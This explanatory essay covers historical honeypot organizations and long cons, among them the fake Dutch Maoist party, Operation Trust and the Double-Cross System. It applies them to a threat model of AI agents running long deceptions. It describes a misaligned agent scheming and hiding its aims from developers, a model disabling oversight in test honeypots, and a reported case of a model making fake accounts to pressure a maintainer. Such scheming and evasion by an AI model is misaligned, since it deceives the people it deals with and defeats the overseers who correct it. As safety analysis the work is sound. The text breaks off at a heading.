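# Honeypot organizations and long-con deception by AI agents

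## What a honeypot organization is and how a long deception works

A honeypot organization appears independent and trustworthy, but an adversary of the people it attracts secretly controls it. Intelligence services and police agencies have run such organizations, some for many years. The spread of AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to act over many steps with little supervision, raises the question of whether an agent could run one too.

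The Marxist-Leninist Party of the Netherlands was a honeypot organization. It announced its foundation in 1969 and sided with Beijing in its quarrel with Moscow. Its leader, Chris Petersen, visited Beijing more than two dozen times and met Mao Zedong. Petersen was in fact Pieter Boevé, a mathematics teacher who worked with the BVD, the Dutch security service. BVD agents wrote every word of the party's newspaper and the Chinese government paid for it, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Fake communist party scam fooled Mao Zedong* (2004). The operation stayed secret until September 2004, when another former BVD man published a book.

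The size of the party is uncertain. Boevé told one reporter that it claimed 600 members but had at most a dozen. Two weeks later he told Castle (*Confessions of a fake Marxist*, 2004) that the Chinese had heard it had about 500 members, but that it really consisted of about 25 agents and 15 sincere recruits. Statewatch's *Netherlands*, citing work by the BVD's own historian, reports that the service also set up a "Socialist Workers Party" with several hundred members, although Boevé believed his was the only wholly fake radical party ever to exist.

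Some honeypot organizations serve law enforcement rather than espionage. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement created the University of Farmington, in Michigan, to catch people who traded in student visas. Michigan Public's *DHS fake University of Farmington snared hundreds in fraudulent immigration scheme* (2019), citing the indictments, reported that undercover agents ran the university and that it had no instructors or classes. It still advertised all the appropriate accreditation and regulatory approvals, according to Inside Higher Ed. Prosecutors said everyone involved knew there was no teaching. Critics said the government had deceived vulnerable students, and in 2024 a federal appeals court allowed students to sue for the money they had paid to enroll.

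### Terms

The Dutch operation was a long con, a deception that first earns trust through honest or useful dealings and later exploits it. Much of the vocabulary for such operations comes from counterintelligence, the work of countering hostile intelligence services.

A double agent is an agent whom one intelligence service believes it controls but who is really controlled by an opposing service. *Observations on the Double Agent*, an article by Begoum that the CIA released in 1994, stresses that a double agent withholds significant information from one service on the orders of the other. Utrecht University's *The story of a Dutch double agent during the Cold War* describes a man who was officially an agent of the foreign branch of the Stasi, the East German secret police, for 20 years, but whose primary loyalty was to the Dutch service and the CIA. Boevé fits the definition less well because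 the Chinese thought he was a political ally, not one of their spies.

A notional agent is an invented person whose reports the deceiver writes. *Terms & Definitions of Interest for Counterintelligence Professionals* (Reagan, 2014), a glossary for US Defense Department staff, includes a CIA definition of "notional" as "existing only in the perception of the target." The glossary also applies the word to organizations, including companies that exist only on paper and supposedly employ intelligence personnel. In this wider sense, most of the members Boevé's party claimed were notional.

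A sock puppet, the online counterpart of a notional agent, is a false account that makes one actor look like several independent people. Running one takes little skill. Retraction Watch (2014), a site that covers withdrawn research, reported that Diederik Stapel, a Dutch psychologist who had committed scientific fraud, admitted to sockpuppeting on the site.

A deceiver also needs a feedback channel, a way to learn what the target believes. In one method Begoum describes, the service passes material designed to provoke a certain action, then watches for that action through a separate operation. Boevé had a simpler channel, because Chinese diplomats in The Hague regularly briefed him on Mao's latest thinking. As long as the briefings, banquets and dollars kept coming, the BVD could infer that Beijing still believed the party was genuine.

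### Other meanings of "honeypot"

In computer security, a honeypot is a decoy machine that attracts hackers so that defenders can study them and waste their time. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, dates the practice to at least the 1980s. Defenders use honeypots mainly because they can watch an attacker directly instead of picking hostile activity out of an enormous volume of ordinary logs. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommend building decoys specifically for autonomous AI attackers.

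The designers of these machines face a trade-off that also applies to false institutions. A "low-interaction" decoy simulates a few services and is cheap and safe, but easy to recognize. A "high-interaction" decoy is generally a real system, which convinces more visitors but costs more to run. Bridges and colleagues cite one team that wrote 20 signatures for the default responses of common decoys and used them to find more than 19,000 decoys on the internet. The University of Farmington was a low-interaction institution. Its paperwork looked right, but anyone who asked to sit in on a lecture would have found that there were none. The Dutch party was closer to a high-interaction decoy. It had a real newspaper and real foreign delegations, and its BVD staff had become experts in Maoist doctrine.

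AI safety researchers use "honeypot" in another sense, to mean a staged temptation that tests whether a model is misaligned, that is, whether it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. *AutoHoney*, a 2026 conference paper, defines these honeypots as "realistic opportunities to pursue a misaligned goal." For example, a model might be given a routine job tidying code where it could also quietly disable a mechanism that oversees it. A model pursuing only the assigned task would have no reason to disable it.

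In both of these uses, people set the trap to catch an intruder or a model. If an AI agent ran a honeypot organization, the agent would set the trap to catch people.

### The two phases of a long con

A long con has a building phase, in which the deceiver behaves well to earn trust, and an exploitation phase, in which they use that trust against the target. Most of what the deceiver says in the building phase is true. Intelligence officers call this true material "chicken feed," which the International Spy Museum's *Language of Espionage* defines as genuine but not seriously damaging intelligence that a service knowingly gives an enemy, through an agent, to establish the agent's good faith. Begoum calls it build-up material and explains that it comes first because the more highly the other service regards the agent, the better it will receive the false reports that follow.

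Telling the truth also has practical advantages for the deceiver. A target checks a new source more carefully than an old one, so an early lie is the most likely to be caught and gains the least. With a true report, the deceiver does not have to invent supporting details or keep the story consistent with other lies.

But the supply of harmless truths is limited. Begoum warns against build-up material that goes beyond what the agent could plausibly know, and against creating a demand in the other service that only real secrets could meet. According to Begoum, Soviet intelligence was willing to give up valuable information to make an important double agent credible.

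A single lie is easier to expose because the target can check it against a fact. Boevé falsely claimed that the party had several hundred members, for example, which a visitor could have refuted by counting heads at a few meetings. But the operation's central lie was about who controlled the party, and reading its newspaper, *De Kommunist*, would not have revealed that.

A good record is weak evidence that a source isn't running a long deception. Suppose that one source in a hundred is hostile, that honest sources never make mistakes, and that the target checks every report. If a hostile source lies in one report out of ten, it has only a 12 percent chance (0.9 to the power of 20) of getting through twenty reports without a lie. Twenty true reports therefore lower the probability that the source is hostile from 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 800. But if a hostile source waits until the twenty-first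 report to lie, its first twenty reports will be as accurate as an honest source's. The probability then stays at 1 in 100, and the target has learned only that the source has been accurate so far.

An independent check, which tests a claim through a source that the suspected deceiver does not control, could have helped the Chinese. They had the means to make one. Castle writes that they knew Petersen's real name but either did not monitor his movements or failed to spot his regular meetings with a BVD controller. They also overlooked that the supposed Maoist had once spoken in public about how to pay less tax. Begoum advises officers who run double agents to seek an independent view of both the agent and the case, if possible from another operation, and never to stop testing.

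The boundary between the phases can be unclear, even in hindsight. The BVD wanted information, and it began collecting as soon as Boevé began to travel. Collecting information harms the target without requiring a new lie, so there was no particular day on which the party turned on its Chinese patrons. The boundary is clearer when the aim is to make the target act on something false, and the target then has at least one false statement to discover.

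### The threat model

Applied to AI, the worry has three steps:

1. An AI agent sets up a body that others will trust, or captures one that they trust already.
2. The agent becomes a source of information, or a gatekeeper, on which others depend.
3. The agent uses that position against them.

Capture dates back at least to the 1920s, when the Soviet secret police, in Operation Trust, took over a network of monarchists and ran it as a resistance movement.

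The agent might be carrying out a deception that people planned, or it might be misaligned and have an aim of its own. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues call it "scheming" when an AI model knowingly and covertly pursues an objective at odds with its developer's intentions. They warn that such behavior could be very hard to detect.

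The argument that either kind of agent could complete all three steps rests largely on analogy with human operations and on short AI incidents. In one incident, which the AI company Anthropic detected in September 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organizations. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, AI agents did 80 to 90 percent of the work. In another, during a 2026 test, the AI model Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer. These incidents are good evidence that agents can carry out many hostile steps in sequence, but much weaker evidence about whether they can sustain a long deception, since neither depended on trust that an agent had built up over months or years.

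Each step also has conditions, and the Dutch operation, as Castle and the Mail & Guardian describe it, met all of them.

| Step | What must hold | How the BVD met the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Set up or capture a body | Identities that others accept | A real teacher under a false name, with a handful of fellow agents |
| | Money | Chinese funding, plus a car and some lost salary from the BVD |
| Become a source or gatekeeper | Continuity of purpose | The same leader and the same service for about two decades |
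| | A target who relies on the body | A Chinese government in search of allies among western communists |
| Use the position | Secrecy, which the earlier steps also require | Seven or eight agents in control, and sincere members who knew nothing |

Identity is in some ways the easiest condition for an AI agent to meet and in others the hardest. Online accounts are easy to get, and others online often cannot tell that they are dealing with an agent. But a bank or a company registry will usually ask for a named human, and so would a host in Beijing. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose persistent, cryptographically verifiable credentials for agents that interact with critical infrastructure, partly because operators have almost no data on agent activity. Such a scheme would not cover an agent that posed as a person outside critical infrastructure.

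A honeypot organization may be easier to fund than it looks, since it can get its targets to pay for the deception by giving them something they value. Boevé said that his operation made a profit because the Chinese "always paid in dollars."

How an agent keeps a long deception going, and whom it has to hide from, depend on whose aim it serves. An agent that works for people can leave the long-term plan to them and has to hide only from the target. Boevé, for example, could leave the plan to the BVD, whose agents never had to deceive it. A misaligned agent would have to carry its aim from one session to the next by itself, perhaps in notes or stored memory that its developers can read. It would also have to hide from those developers, who may have its trajectory, the full record of what it said and did during its tasks.

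Whether a target comes to rely on a fake organization depends as much on the target as on the deceiver. China was already courting western communists after its split with Moscow, so the BVD only had to encourage Boevé to play along. The party also drew in people nobody had set out to deceive. One Dutch academic gave it 20 percent of his salary, and in 2004 he wanted the BVD to pay him back.

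## Operation Trust: a resistance movement run by the secret police

Operation Trust was a deception that the Soviet secret police ran against exiled opponents of the Bolsheviks from about 1921 to 1927. Officers of the Cheka, which became the GPU in 1922, presented a monarchist group in Moscow as a powerful underground movement preparing to take over the state. For several years, they shaped much of what Russian exiles and several foreign intelligence services believed about the country.

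More than a million people had left Russia after the civil war, and the defeated White armies still had many of their commanders. *The Trust* (Roth, 2025) describes the exile leaders the operation set out to reach. Grand Duke Nikolai Nikolayevich, a member of the fallen dynasty, lived near Paris and led the Supreme Monarchist Council. General Pyotr Wrangel, whose headquarters were near Belgrade, wanted to hold the exiles together and wait. His deputy, General Alexander Kutepov, believed that only force and terrorism would bring down the Bolsheviks, and later formed his own combat unit.

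### The takeover of a monarchist group

In November 1921 Alexander Yakushev, an aristocrat who had served the tsar and now worked as a Soviet transport official, stopped in Tallinn, the capital of Estonia. He told Yuri Artamonov, a former White officer, that many officials in Moscow secretly opposed the Bolsheviks. Artamonov described the conversation in a letter to the Monarchist Council in Berlin, which Thomas Rid quotes in his chapter *The Trust* (Macmillan, 2020). According to the letter, Yakushev had said that Russia's next government would come from people inside the country, not from the exiles, and Artamonov wrote of him, "He is what we need." The Cheka obtained the letter, so it knew from the start that the exiles would welcome this message from Yakushev.

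The Cheka arrested Yakushev in Moscow, and within months he was working for it. Accounts of how it won him over conflict. A 1969 CIA study (released by Gates, 1988) gives two of them. Eduard Opperput, a Soviet agent who later fled abroad, testified that he had shared a death cell with Yakushev and talked him into cooperating. Lev Nikulin, a Soviet writer, described weeks of interrogation by Artur Artuzov, the counterintelligence officer who later managed the Trust. In Nikulin's version, Yakushev fainted when Artuzov showed him the letter.

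Wraga (1950), a former Polish intelligence officer, suggested a further motive in *The 'Trust' The History of a Soviet Provocation Operation*. He wrote that Yakushev had come to hate the exiles because their careless talk had left him waiting for execution.

Yakushev went on to represent the Monarchist Union of Central Russia. One of the main disputes about the operation is whether the Cheka invented this group or captured it. Wraga wrote that the Cheka invented it and staffed it with its own officers, and that Yakushev was its only actual monarchist. The émigré editors who published his article disagreed in a footnote. The CIA study also rejected the idea, arguing that monarchists in hiding were too suspicious to join a group the police had made up. *The Trust* (Harris, 1985) reports that the party leadership told the Cheka to infiltrate an existing group rather than crush it. It also quotes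 Nikulin's statement that the GPU arrested the union's genuine members when the operation ended. Capture seems likelier, and it would have given the Cheka people with real pasts, which are hard to fabricate.

Some of the leaders had real credentials too. Andrei Zayonchkovsky, a tsarist general whom the exiles knew well, became chairman because the secret police threatened to kill his daughter, and he did almost nothing in the role. Nikolai Potapov, another general from the old army, took leave from the Red Army's staff to play his part. Exiles who asked about either man would have learned that he was who he claimed to be.

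The union called itself the Moscow Municipal Credit Association for cover. New businesses were opening all over Russia because Lenin's New Economic Policy had allowed limited private trade. In letters abroad, the union became "the Trust" and communists became "competitors." The CIA writers thought this code childishly simple.

Artamonov had no such objection. While Yakushev was still in prison, a Cheka officer calling himself Kolesnikov visited Tallinn and said that his good friend Yakushev was ill in Siberia and that the union had about 400 members. Artamonov agreed to work with it, and Roman Birk, who worked at the Estonian embassy in Moscow, began carrying the letters. The exiles sent the strength and location of their military units, and the Cheka sent doctored information back. Like the people who ran the Dutch party, the Cheka collected information well before it tried to make anyone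 act.

### What the exiles and foreign services received and gave

In November 1922 Yakushev went to Germany to meet the exile leaders. Artuzov had coached him to tell them that communism was losing its hold, that the Trust would handle all intelligence work inside Russia, and that foreign intervention or exile terrorism would only drive Russians back to the Bolsheviks. Artuzov also told him to praise the Grand Duke as the only possible leader. According to the CIA writers, the Grand Duke's circle knew less than any other exiles about conditions in Russia, so it was likely to be the least critical.

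The Monarchist Council agreed to appoint representatives to deal with the Trust. In August 1923 Yakushev and Potapov met with the Grand Duke for three hours. They repeated his own opinions to him, and he promised to cooperate. Yakushev then used the prestige of that meeting to reach a working agreement with Kutepov.

The Trust also dealt with foreign intelligence services. Harris repeats a Soviet defector's claim that ten governments supported it, but the CIA writers found evidence of contact with only four services: those of Estonia, Poland, Finland and Britain. These services received frequent reports on Soviet economic and military affairs. Soviet officers fabricated most of the material but included enough accurate data to make it credible. In return, Yakushev asked mainly for help with communications, so foreign diplomats carried the GPU's letters in their own sealed bags. Wraga adds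 that the GPU learned how the services worked together and made them compete for the Trust's favor.

People crossed the Soviet border at "windows," places where the guards supposedly belonged to the Trust. These crossings were probably the most convincing evidence that the Trust was a real resistance movement. An exile who went into Russia and came back safely had seen that the Trust could get people past the guards, but he could not see that the guards were obeying the GPU. An AI agent would find this kind of proof hard to copy because it depended on controlling a physical border.

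The GPU staged other scenes for visitors. One was for the Eurasianists, émigré scholars who believed that Russia was neither European nor Asian but a continent of its own. According to Wraga, the GPU held a secret Eurasianist conference near Moscow where every participant was a GPU agent except one professor from abroad. He estimated that the Trust contained about fifty separate cover stories by 1927.

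#### Kutepov

The Trust gave Kutepov's couriers a route into Russia and promised him that an uprising was coming. In return, he held back his attacks. Accounts differ on how far he believed in the Trust. Wraga recalled that he had complete confidence in it, but Harris writes that he always had reservations and sent some agents into Russia without the Trust's knowledge.

It is also unclear how much violence the Trust prevented. Harris quotes the historian Paul Blackstock, who thought that without the Trust, the Berlin monarchists would still have done little, but Kutepov's teams would have attacked sooner. The timing of a later attack supports his view of Kutepov's teams. In June 1927, less than two months after the Trust was exposed, one of them bombed a communist meeting hall in Leningrad.

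#### Reilly

Sidney Reilly was a British agent who had plotted to overthrow the Bolsheviks in 1918 and escaped a Soviet death sentence. Maria Shults, Kutepov's niece and one of his couriers, sincerely believed in the Trust and recommended it to Reilly in early 1925. N. N. Bunakov, Kutepov's representative in Helsinki, was more skeptical. According to Roth, Yakushev won him over by promising to get Bunakov's brother out of Russia. Yakushev kept the promise that August, which required very little of the GPU.

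In late September Yakushev persuaded Reilly to briefly visit the Trust's leaders. Reilly crossed from Finland through a border "window" and never came back. Wraga had heard that the GPU at first planned to let him return, but that Reilly realized who was running the Trust and could not hide it. Harris instead writes that Stalin ordered Reilly's arrest and execution.

According to Harris, the Soviet authorities announced that Reilly had died in a shooting at the border. This story would have spared the Trust the blame, but his capture had made other believers suspicious, and British intelligence had lost confidence in the Trust by that autumn.

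#### Shulgin

The GPU next tried to repair the Trust's reputation through Vasily Shulgin, a prominent monarchist journalist. His son had been missing in Crimea since 1920, and the Trust offered Shulgin a secret trip to search for him. Wrangel warned Shulgin not to go. Shulgin crossed the border in December 1925 and visited Kiev, Moscow and Leningrad. Trust members managed his travel and had long political conversations with him everywhere he went. He found no trace of his son, but he became convinced that the Trust was strong and that Russia was recovering.

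Yakushev then suggested that Shulgin write a book. Shulgin worried that it would endanger his hosts, so he sent the draft to Moscow for them to check. Wraga writes that Artuzov proofread it. In *Three Capitals*, published in early 1927, Shulgin reported that Bolshevism was on its way out and that outsiders had little need to interfere. The book gave readers abroad a known anti-communist's eyewitness account of Russia, but the Trust had arranged what he saw and its managers had edited the text.

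### Savinkov and Syndicate-2

The GPU lured Boris Savinkov back to Russia through Syndicate-2, an operation it ran alongside the Trust. Many accounts credit the Trust instead. Harris, for example, names Savinkov and Reilly as the Trust's two most important victims. The confusion is understandable because Artuzov managed both operations.

The GPU needed a second front organization because Savinkov would not have worked with the first, which was monarchist. He was a revolutionary who had organized the assassinations of tsarist officials and detested monarchists as much as he detested Bolsheviks. According to the CIA study, the GPU invented an anti-communist group called the Liberal Democrats, which supposedly lacked only an able leader. Felix Dzerzhinsky, the head of the secret police, expected this to appeal to Savinkov's vanity.

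The GPU had captured two of Savinkov's followers, his aide Leonid Sheshenya and a man named Zekunov, and both agreed to cooperate. Zekunov went to Poland with news of the Liberal Democrats and some military documents for Polish intelligence. The documents were outdated but genuine, unlike most of what the Trust supplied. The CIA writers considered this a major concession, which the GPU made because it needed Savinkov to believe that the group was real.

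Savinkov tried several times to check whether the group was real. He at first refused to meet its emissary, a GPU officer, and sent a follower named Fomichev to inspect the group in Moscow. The GPU staged everything Fomichev saw. Savinkov also sent Sergei Pavlovsky, one of his closest lieutenants, and the GPU arrested him. According to one Russian account, Savinkov and Pavlovsky had agreed that Pavlovsky would leave the full stop off a sentence if he ever wrote under arrest. GPU cipher clerks worked out the signal in his letter and made him rewrite it, and Savinkov took the correct punctuation as a sign that Pavlovsky was free.

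These precautions were sensible, but each relied on a messenger whom the GPU could deceive or arrest once he entered Russia. Savinkov crossed the border in August 1924, against Reilly's advice, and the GPU arrested him in Minsk. A court sentenced him to death, but the government reduced the sentence to ten years. He died in May 1925 after falling from a window of the Lubyanka, the secret police headquarters. Whether he jumped or someone pushed him remains unknown.

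### Doubts and the Polish test

Some exiles suspected the Trust almost immediately. On his first visit to Germany, Yakushev met three of Wrangel's representatives. One of them, N. Chebyshev, told his colleagues afterward that Yakushev was a Cheka stooge. He thought Yakushev's monarchist views were too neat for a man who had spent years under Soviet rule. Shulgin, who was also there, was convinced Yakushev was sincere. Wrangel never agreed to meet Yakushev.

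Polish intelligence had serious doubts about the Trust by early 1925, and Wraga gives three reasons. Material from other sources did not support the Trust's claim that the Soviet system was softening. An officer on the frontier repeatedly reported that the Trust's people and information looked suspicious. And a Polish officer in Tallinn began, on his own initiative, to read the Trust mail he handled. He found glaring contradictions and a carelessness about security that made no sense for a group supposedly hiding from the secret police.

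In 1926 Józef Piłsudski became Poland's war minister and complained that his intelligence officers relied too heavily on the Trust. As Wraga tells it, Piłsudski ordered them to demand the Soviet mobilization plan. Yakushev usually accepted any request, but this time he was visibly unhappy. He said the Trust had nobody in the right section of the Soviet general staff and would have to bribe outsiders, and the Poles promised to pay.

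Several months later the plan arrived with supporting documents. Piłsudski returned it marked "Counterfeit." His analysts took some weeks more to work out what was wrong with it. The plan showed the main Soviet force gathering on the southern part of the front, and it gave false figures for railway capacity to make this plausible. When Yakushev was confronted with the verdict, his explanations only deepened the suspicion.

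The test was well designed. The Trust could fill its ordinary reports with whatever was safe to disclose, but this request forced it to hand over a real military secret, admit that it could not get the plan, or forge a long technical document that the Poles could check against what they knew of the railways.

Wraga's account needs some caution. He writes as an insider, but he took charge of the Polish general staff's intelligence desk for the East only in late 1931 and studied the Trust dossier after that, as Dryblak shows in *How to Defeat the USSR?* (2025). Dryblak confirms that Captain Michał Talikowski, who headed the desk in 1926, obtained a mobilization plan. But he describes it as the plan of a single unit, the 52nd Rifle Division, which alone could hardly have shown where the whole Red Army would gather. Dryblak, writing in English, also says that another officer, Colonel Czesław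 Pawłowicz, "forged" the plan, which probably means that Pawłowicz identified it as a forgery. The Poles probably did obtain a false plan and recognize it, but the story of Piłsudski's quick verdict comes from Wraga.

### Why the warnings failed

Polish officers took their doubts to Kutepov, who was indignant. Soon afterward, Wraga writes, a rumor spread among the exiles that Soviet agents inside Polish intelligence were trying to sabotage the monarchists' work. Anyone who believed the rumor would see each new Polish warning as further evidence against the Poles.

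Wraga thought the exiles were especially easy to deceive because the Trust told them what they hoped was true, that they could expect to recover their country without much effort or risk. Expressing doubts seemed like an insult to brave people who were risking their lives in Russia, and the Trust's admirers shouted doubters down.

The foreign services had less excuse. The Trust was cheap, and nearly every week a diplomatic bag brought its sealed envelopes with answers to almost any question, so the services saw little reason to spend money on dangerous missions of their own. Wraga observed that they gradually gave up their other methods, which left them with less and less information to check the Trust's reports against.

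They also counted the same endorsement more than once. The services trusted Yakushev because exile generals vouched for him, and the larger services regarded the smaller ones bordering Russia as experts. A service that received similar reports from an exile general and a friendly neighbor might have thought it had two sources, when both were passing on the Trust's material. Because the Trust had set the services competing with one another, they were less likely to compare sources and discover this.

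The Trust seemed to move people across the border with suspicious ease, but it claimed to have members throughout the Soviet government, including the GPU. A genuine group with such members could have done the same. This ease was therefore a reason to check further, but it could not by itself prove that the Trust was fake.

### Opperput's flight

On April 13, 1927, Eduard Opperput, the Trust's head of finance, crossed illegally into Finland with his lover, Maria Shults, and presented himself as a defector. He announced that the GPU had controlled the Trust from the beginning. Shulgin, whose book had just appeared, had to publish a postscript admitting he had been wrong.

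Opperput's motives remain in dispute. Harris reports that he fled because he thought the GPU was about to kill him. Others believed the GPU had sent him to close an operation that was already failing and to do as much damage as possible while doing so. His revelations humiliated the exiles, and he hinted that the chief of the Polish general staff was a Soviet agent. According to Wraga, neither the Finns nor the exile leaders ever questioned him thoroughly, so he told them only what he wanted to.

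Opperput then urged the exiles to resume terrorism and offered to help. Kutepov, whose niece still trusted Opperput, let him take part. At the end of May, Shults and Opperput returned to Russia with one team while another headed for Leningrad. The Leningrad team carried out its bombing and escaped. Wraga thought it succeeded because it had departed from Opperput's instructions. The Soviet authorities announced that everyone in the other team had died, and later that Opperput had carried a diary implicating Kutepov and British intelligence.

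The diary is hard to believe, and Roth cites reports that Opperput was working for Soviet intelligence in China a year later. An official Soviet account from 1928 also left him out of the raid. This suggests that he was still a Soviet agent, but it does not establish why he left in April. He could have fled in fear and then bargained his way back by betraying the raid.

### How much of the story is reliable

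Outside historians have seen only a selection of the Trust files. John Costello, a Western historian who gained limited access to them, reported in 1993 that they filled 37 volumes, while Rid gives the number as 38. Costello's co-author, Oleg Tsarev, was a former KGB spokesman. The files contained so many double agents, changing code names and overlapping deceptions that historians in the Russian intelligence service had trouble separating fact from fantasy. Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who defected, said the files were held in special collections at the Lubyanka.

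Several of the best-known accounts also share a source. Nikulin published a semi-fictional book about the Trust in the 1960s, after long interviews with one of the Soviet officers involved. The CIA study of the Trust drew heavily on Nikulin. Rid considers that study the most authoritative source on the Trust and notes that it agrees in many important details with an account that Russia's foreign intelligence service published in 1997. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the CIA study's information came from the Soviet side. Harris quotes a RAND study, and Gates noticed that at least one of those quotations was almost identical to the CIA text.

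The historian Richard Spence, whose work Roth summarizes, found in Dzerzhinsky's papers a secret 1924 report with complaints about insufficient resources and another from 1925 that was in effect a plea for the operation to continue. Spence argues that the Trust never controlled the exiles and that its legend has been more successful than the operation was. Roth thinks Spence goes too far, and that the Trust helped the Bolsheviks gain time after the civil war without having to fool everyone.

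The parts of the story that exiles and foreign officers witnessed are the best established. Yakushev met the exile leaders, Shulgin published his book, and Reilly crossed the border and vanished. Accounts of conversations inside Soviet prisons and offices are much less certain, as are claims about how cleverly Artuzov planned the operation.

### Later operations on the same model

Soviet intelligence ran similar deceptions against Japan in the 1920s and 1930s, including Shogun, Dreamers and Maki Mirage. In these operations it controlled supposedly anti-Soviet activity to draw in Japanese intelligence.

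Operation Scherhorn applied the idea to a fictitious military unit. In 1944 Soviet officers used a captured German lieutenant colonel, Heinrich Scherhorn, to persuade the German command that a large German force was still fighting behind Soviet lines in Belarus. The Germans flew in supplies, radio operators and commandos, whom the Soviets captured. They awarded Scherhorn the Knight's Cross and kept supporting the force until the last days of the war. Many of the details come from the memoirs of Pavel Sudoplatov, who directed the operation, so they warrant the same caution as Soviet accounts of the Trust.

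The closest successor to the Trust was Operation Cezary, in communist Poland. Freedom and Independence (WiN) was the country's largest underground organization after the Second World War. The security service arrested the last members of its real leadership in late 1947, then created a false one called the "5th Command." It lasted longer than any of the four real commands before it, according to Siewierski, in *Kroków siedem do końca [Seven steps till the end]*, a review of Piotr Lipiński's book on the operation. The security service invented the false command's leader, "J. J. Kowalski," much as British officers had invented notional agents during the war. But several of the people around him were real underground veterans whom the service had recruited.

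The false command misled the CIA and the British Secret Intelligence Service. Siewierski reports that the command collected radios, cash and several hundred kilograms of gold meant for the resistance, as well as an American plan called "Volcano." Frazik, a Polish historian, writes that the security service used at least several dozen agents in the operation, only a few of whom knew its real purpose. This made the deception easier to protect because the other agents could not reveal it.

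At the end of 1952 the security service closed the false command, mainly because it feared the Americans were about to discover the truth. It then publicized the deception to ridicule the CIA and divide Polish exiles. Security-service schools were still teaching Cezary as a model in the 1980s, according to *70. rocznica zakończenia operacji „Cezary”* (Frydrych-Dominiak, 2022). Colonel Adam Boryczka, who had played an important part in the command without knowing it was false, stayed in prison until 1967.

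## The Double-Cross System and the Englandspiel: captured agents who kept their handlers' trust

During the Second World War, British and German intelligence officers captured each other's spies and went on sending reports in their names. MI5, Britain's security service, did this with Germany's agents through the Double-Cross System. In the occupied Netherlands, German officers did it with agents sent from London, in the Englandspiel, or "England game." The Soviet secret police had to win the enemy's confidence from nothing with the Trust, but the British and Germans started with agents the enemy had picked and wanted to succeed.

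### How MI5 took over Germany's spies

The first important case was an electrical engineer codenamed Snow. He had given the British technical information from his business trips to Germany, but in 1936 they intercepted a letter showing that he was also dealing with German intelligence. During the war he radioed Hamburg from a prison cell while a warder watched, according to HistoryNet. The Germans often gave new spies an emergency contact in Britain. In the early days that contact was almost always an agent MI5 already controlled, so each captured agent could help MI5 catch the next.

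In *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, Masterman (1972) claimed that MI5 "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country." Masterman, an Oxford historian who helped run the system, wrote the book as a secret report in the summer of 1945. His claim covers only spies, and only the period from mid-1940, when the fall of France cut off easy travel to Britain, until the Allied armies returned to France in 1944. The Germans had other sources on Britain, including aerial photographs, intercepted radio messages, prisoners of war and neutral embassies.

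MI5 now says it turned 120 German agents. Masterman reported about the same number of personal files but added that many of the cases never developed and others were not very important.

Running double agents was expensive. A single captured parachutist might need a case officer, a radio operator, two guards and a housekeeper, as well as an identity card and a cover story for the neighbors. But the Germans, like the Chinese government with its Dutch Maoists, unknowingly funded the operation against them. They sent about £85,000 to maintain their agents between 1940 and 1945, which made the system practically self-supporting.

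### Choosing which truths to send

An agent who never answered his handlers' questions would soon have lost their trust, so MI5 had to send the enemy accurate information. MI5 could not judge alone what was safe to send. If it confirmed the site of an aircraft factory, German bombers might attack it the following week. In January 1941 the heads of military intelligence and their colleagues therefore set up the Twenty Committee, named for the Roman numeral XX, a double cross. Its members came from MI5, the foreign intelligence service MI6, the armed services and the home defense authorities. They met every week until May 1945.

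No message could go to the Germans without written approval. The service directors of intelligence were responsible for military information, and Sir Findlater Stewart of the Home Defence Executive was responsible for civilian matters. If the Germans asked about the airfield at Northolt, for example, the agent or a stand-in would go and look at it as a spy would, taking care that nobody noticed him. The Air Ministry then read his report and might cross out three-quarters of it. MI5 had to replace the cuts with something harmless and plausible, which the ministry also had to approve.

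These visits kept an agent from knowing more than a spy could have seen, and they prepared him for questioning. An agent who claimed to have an assistant was expected to have met a real person who fitted the part, because he might have to describe that person to his German handlers in Lisbon.

The agents' reports also had to fit together. If two agents contradicted each other on an easily checked fact, the Germans might distrust both, but reports that matched too closely would also look suspicious. Two officers did little but file and analyze what each agent had sent and received. The files on Snow ran to 35 volumes and those on Garbo, the most successful agent, to more than 50. Masterman thought the files were too long because the essential facts got lost in the detail. An AI agent with a searchable record of its own messages would find it far easier to keep its reports consistent.

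### Decrypted traffic as a feedback channel

German handlers in neutral countries radioed their agents' reports to Berlin, and British codebreakers read German intelligence traffic, so MI5 could see whether a report had reached Berlin and whether anyone there believed it. Masterman referred to these decrypts only as "secret sources." *OSS Double Agent Operations*, an article on the CIA's website, uses their wartime name, Ultra, and explains that the British wanted one American office to handle both double-agent missions and the Ultra traffic on German intelligence.

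MI5 could use the decrypts to settle doubts about a particular agent. In late 1943 it feared that the Germans mistrusted an agent codenamed Brutus, and it hesitated to use him to protect the invasion of France. The decrypts showed that the fear was unfounded, and in January 1944 the British decided to use him. MI5 also watched what the Germans paid each agent, what they asked him and what they let slip when they met him. These signs were less direct than the decrypts, but a handler who stopped paying an agent probably no longer trusted him.

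MI5 took much longer to accept that there were no other German spies in Britain who could expose its agents' lies. One agent had instructions to order late breakfasts at a London hotel in November 1940 and wait for a German contact to approach him, which suggested that Germany had another spy in the country. MI5 cleared each message as if an undiscovered spy might check it. Masterman later regretted this caution because he thought it had wasted opportunities to deceive.

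Some dangers came from people MI5 did not control. A man codenamed Ostro, working from the Iberian Peninsula, sold the Germans reports from invented agents in England. The Twenty Committee worried that he might guess the site of the invasion by luck, and it considered several schemes to get rid of him, none of which worked.

Germans who wanted to change sides were an even greater danger. If an officer of the Abwehr, German military intelligence, told the British which spies he knew of in England, his colleagues would expect the British to arrest them. If the spies kept reporting as usual, the Germans would realize that the British controlled them. One contact, codenamed Artist, knew that the double agent Tricycle was working for the British. In early May 1944 the Germans lured Artist out of Portugal and took him to Germany. MI5 had to stop using Tricycle a month before the invasion and could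 only hope that Artist would not reveal the rest. The invasion came before the Germans had worked out what he knew.

### Garbo and his invented agents

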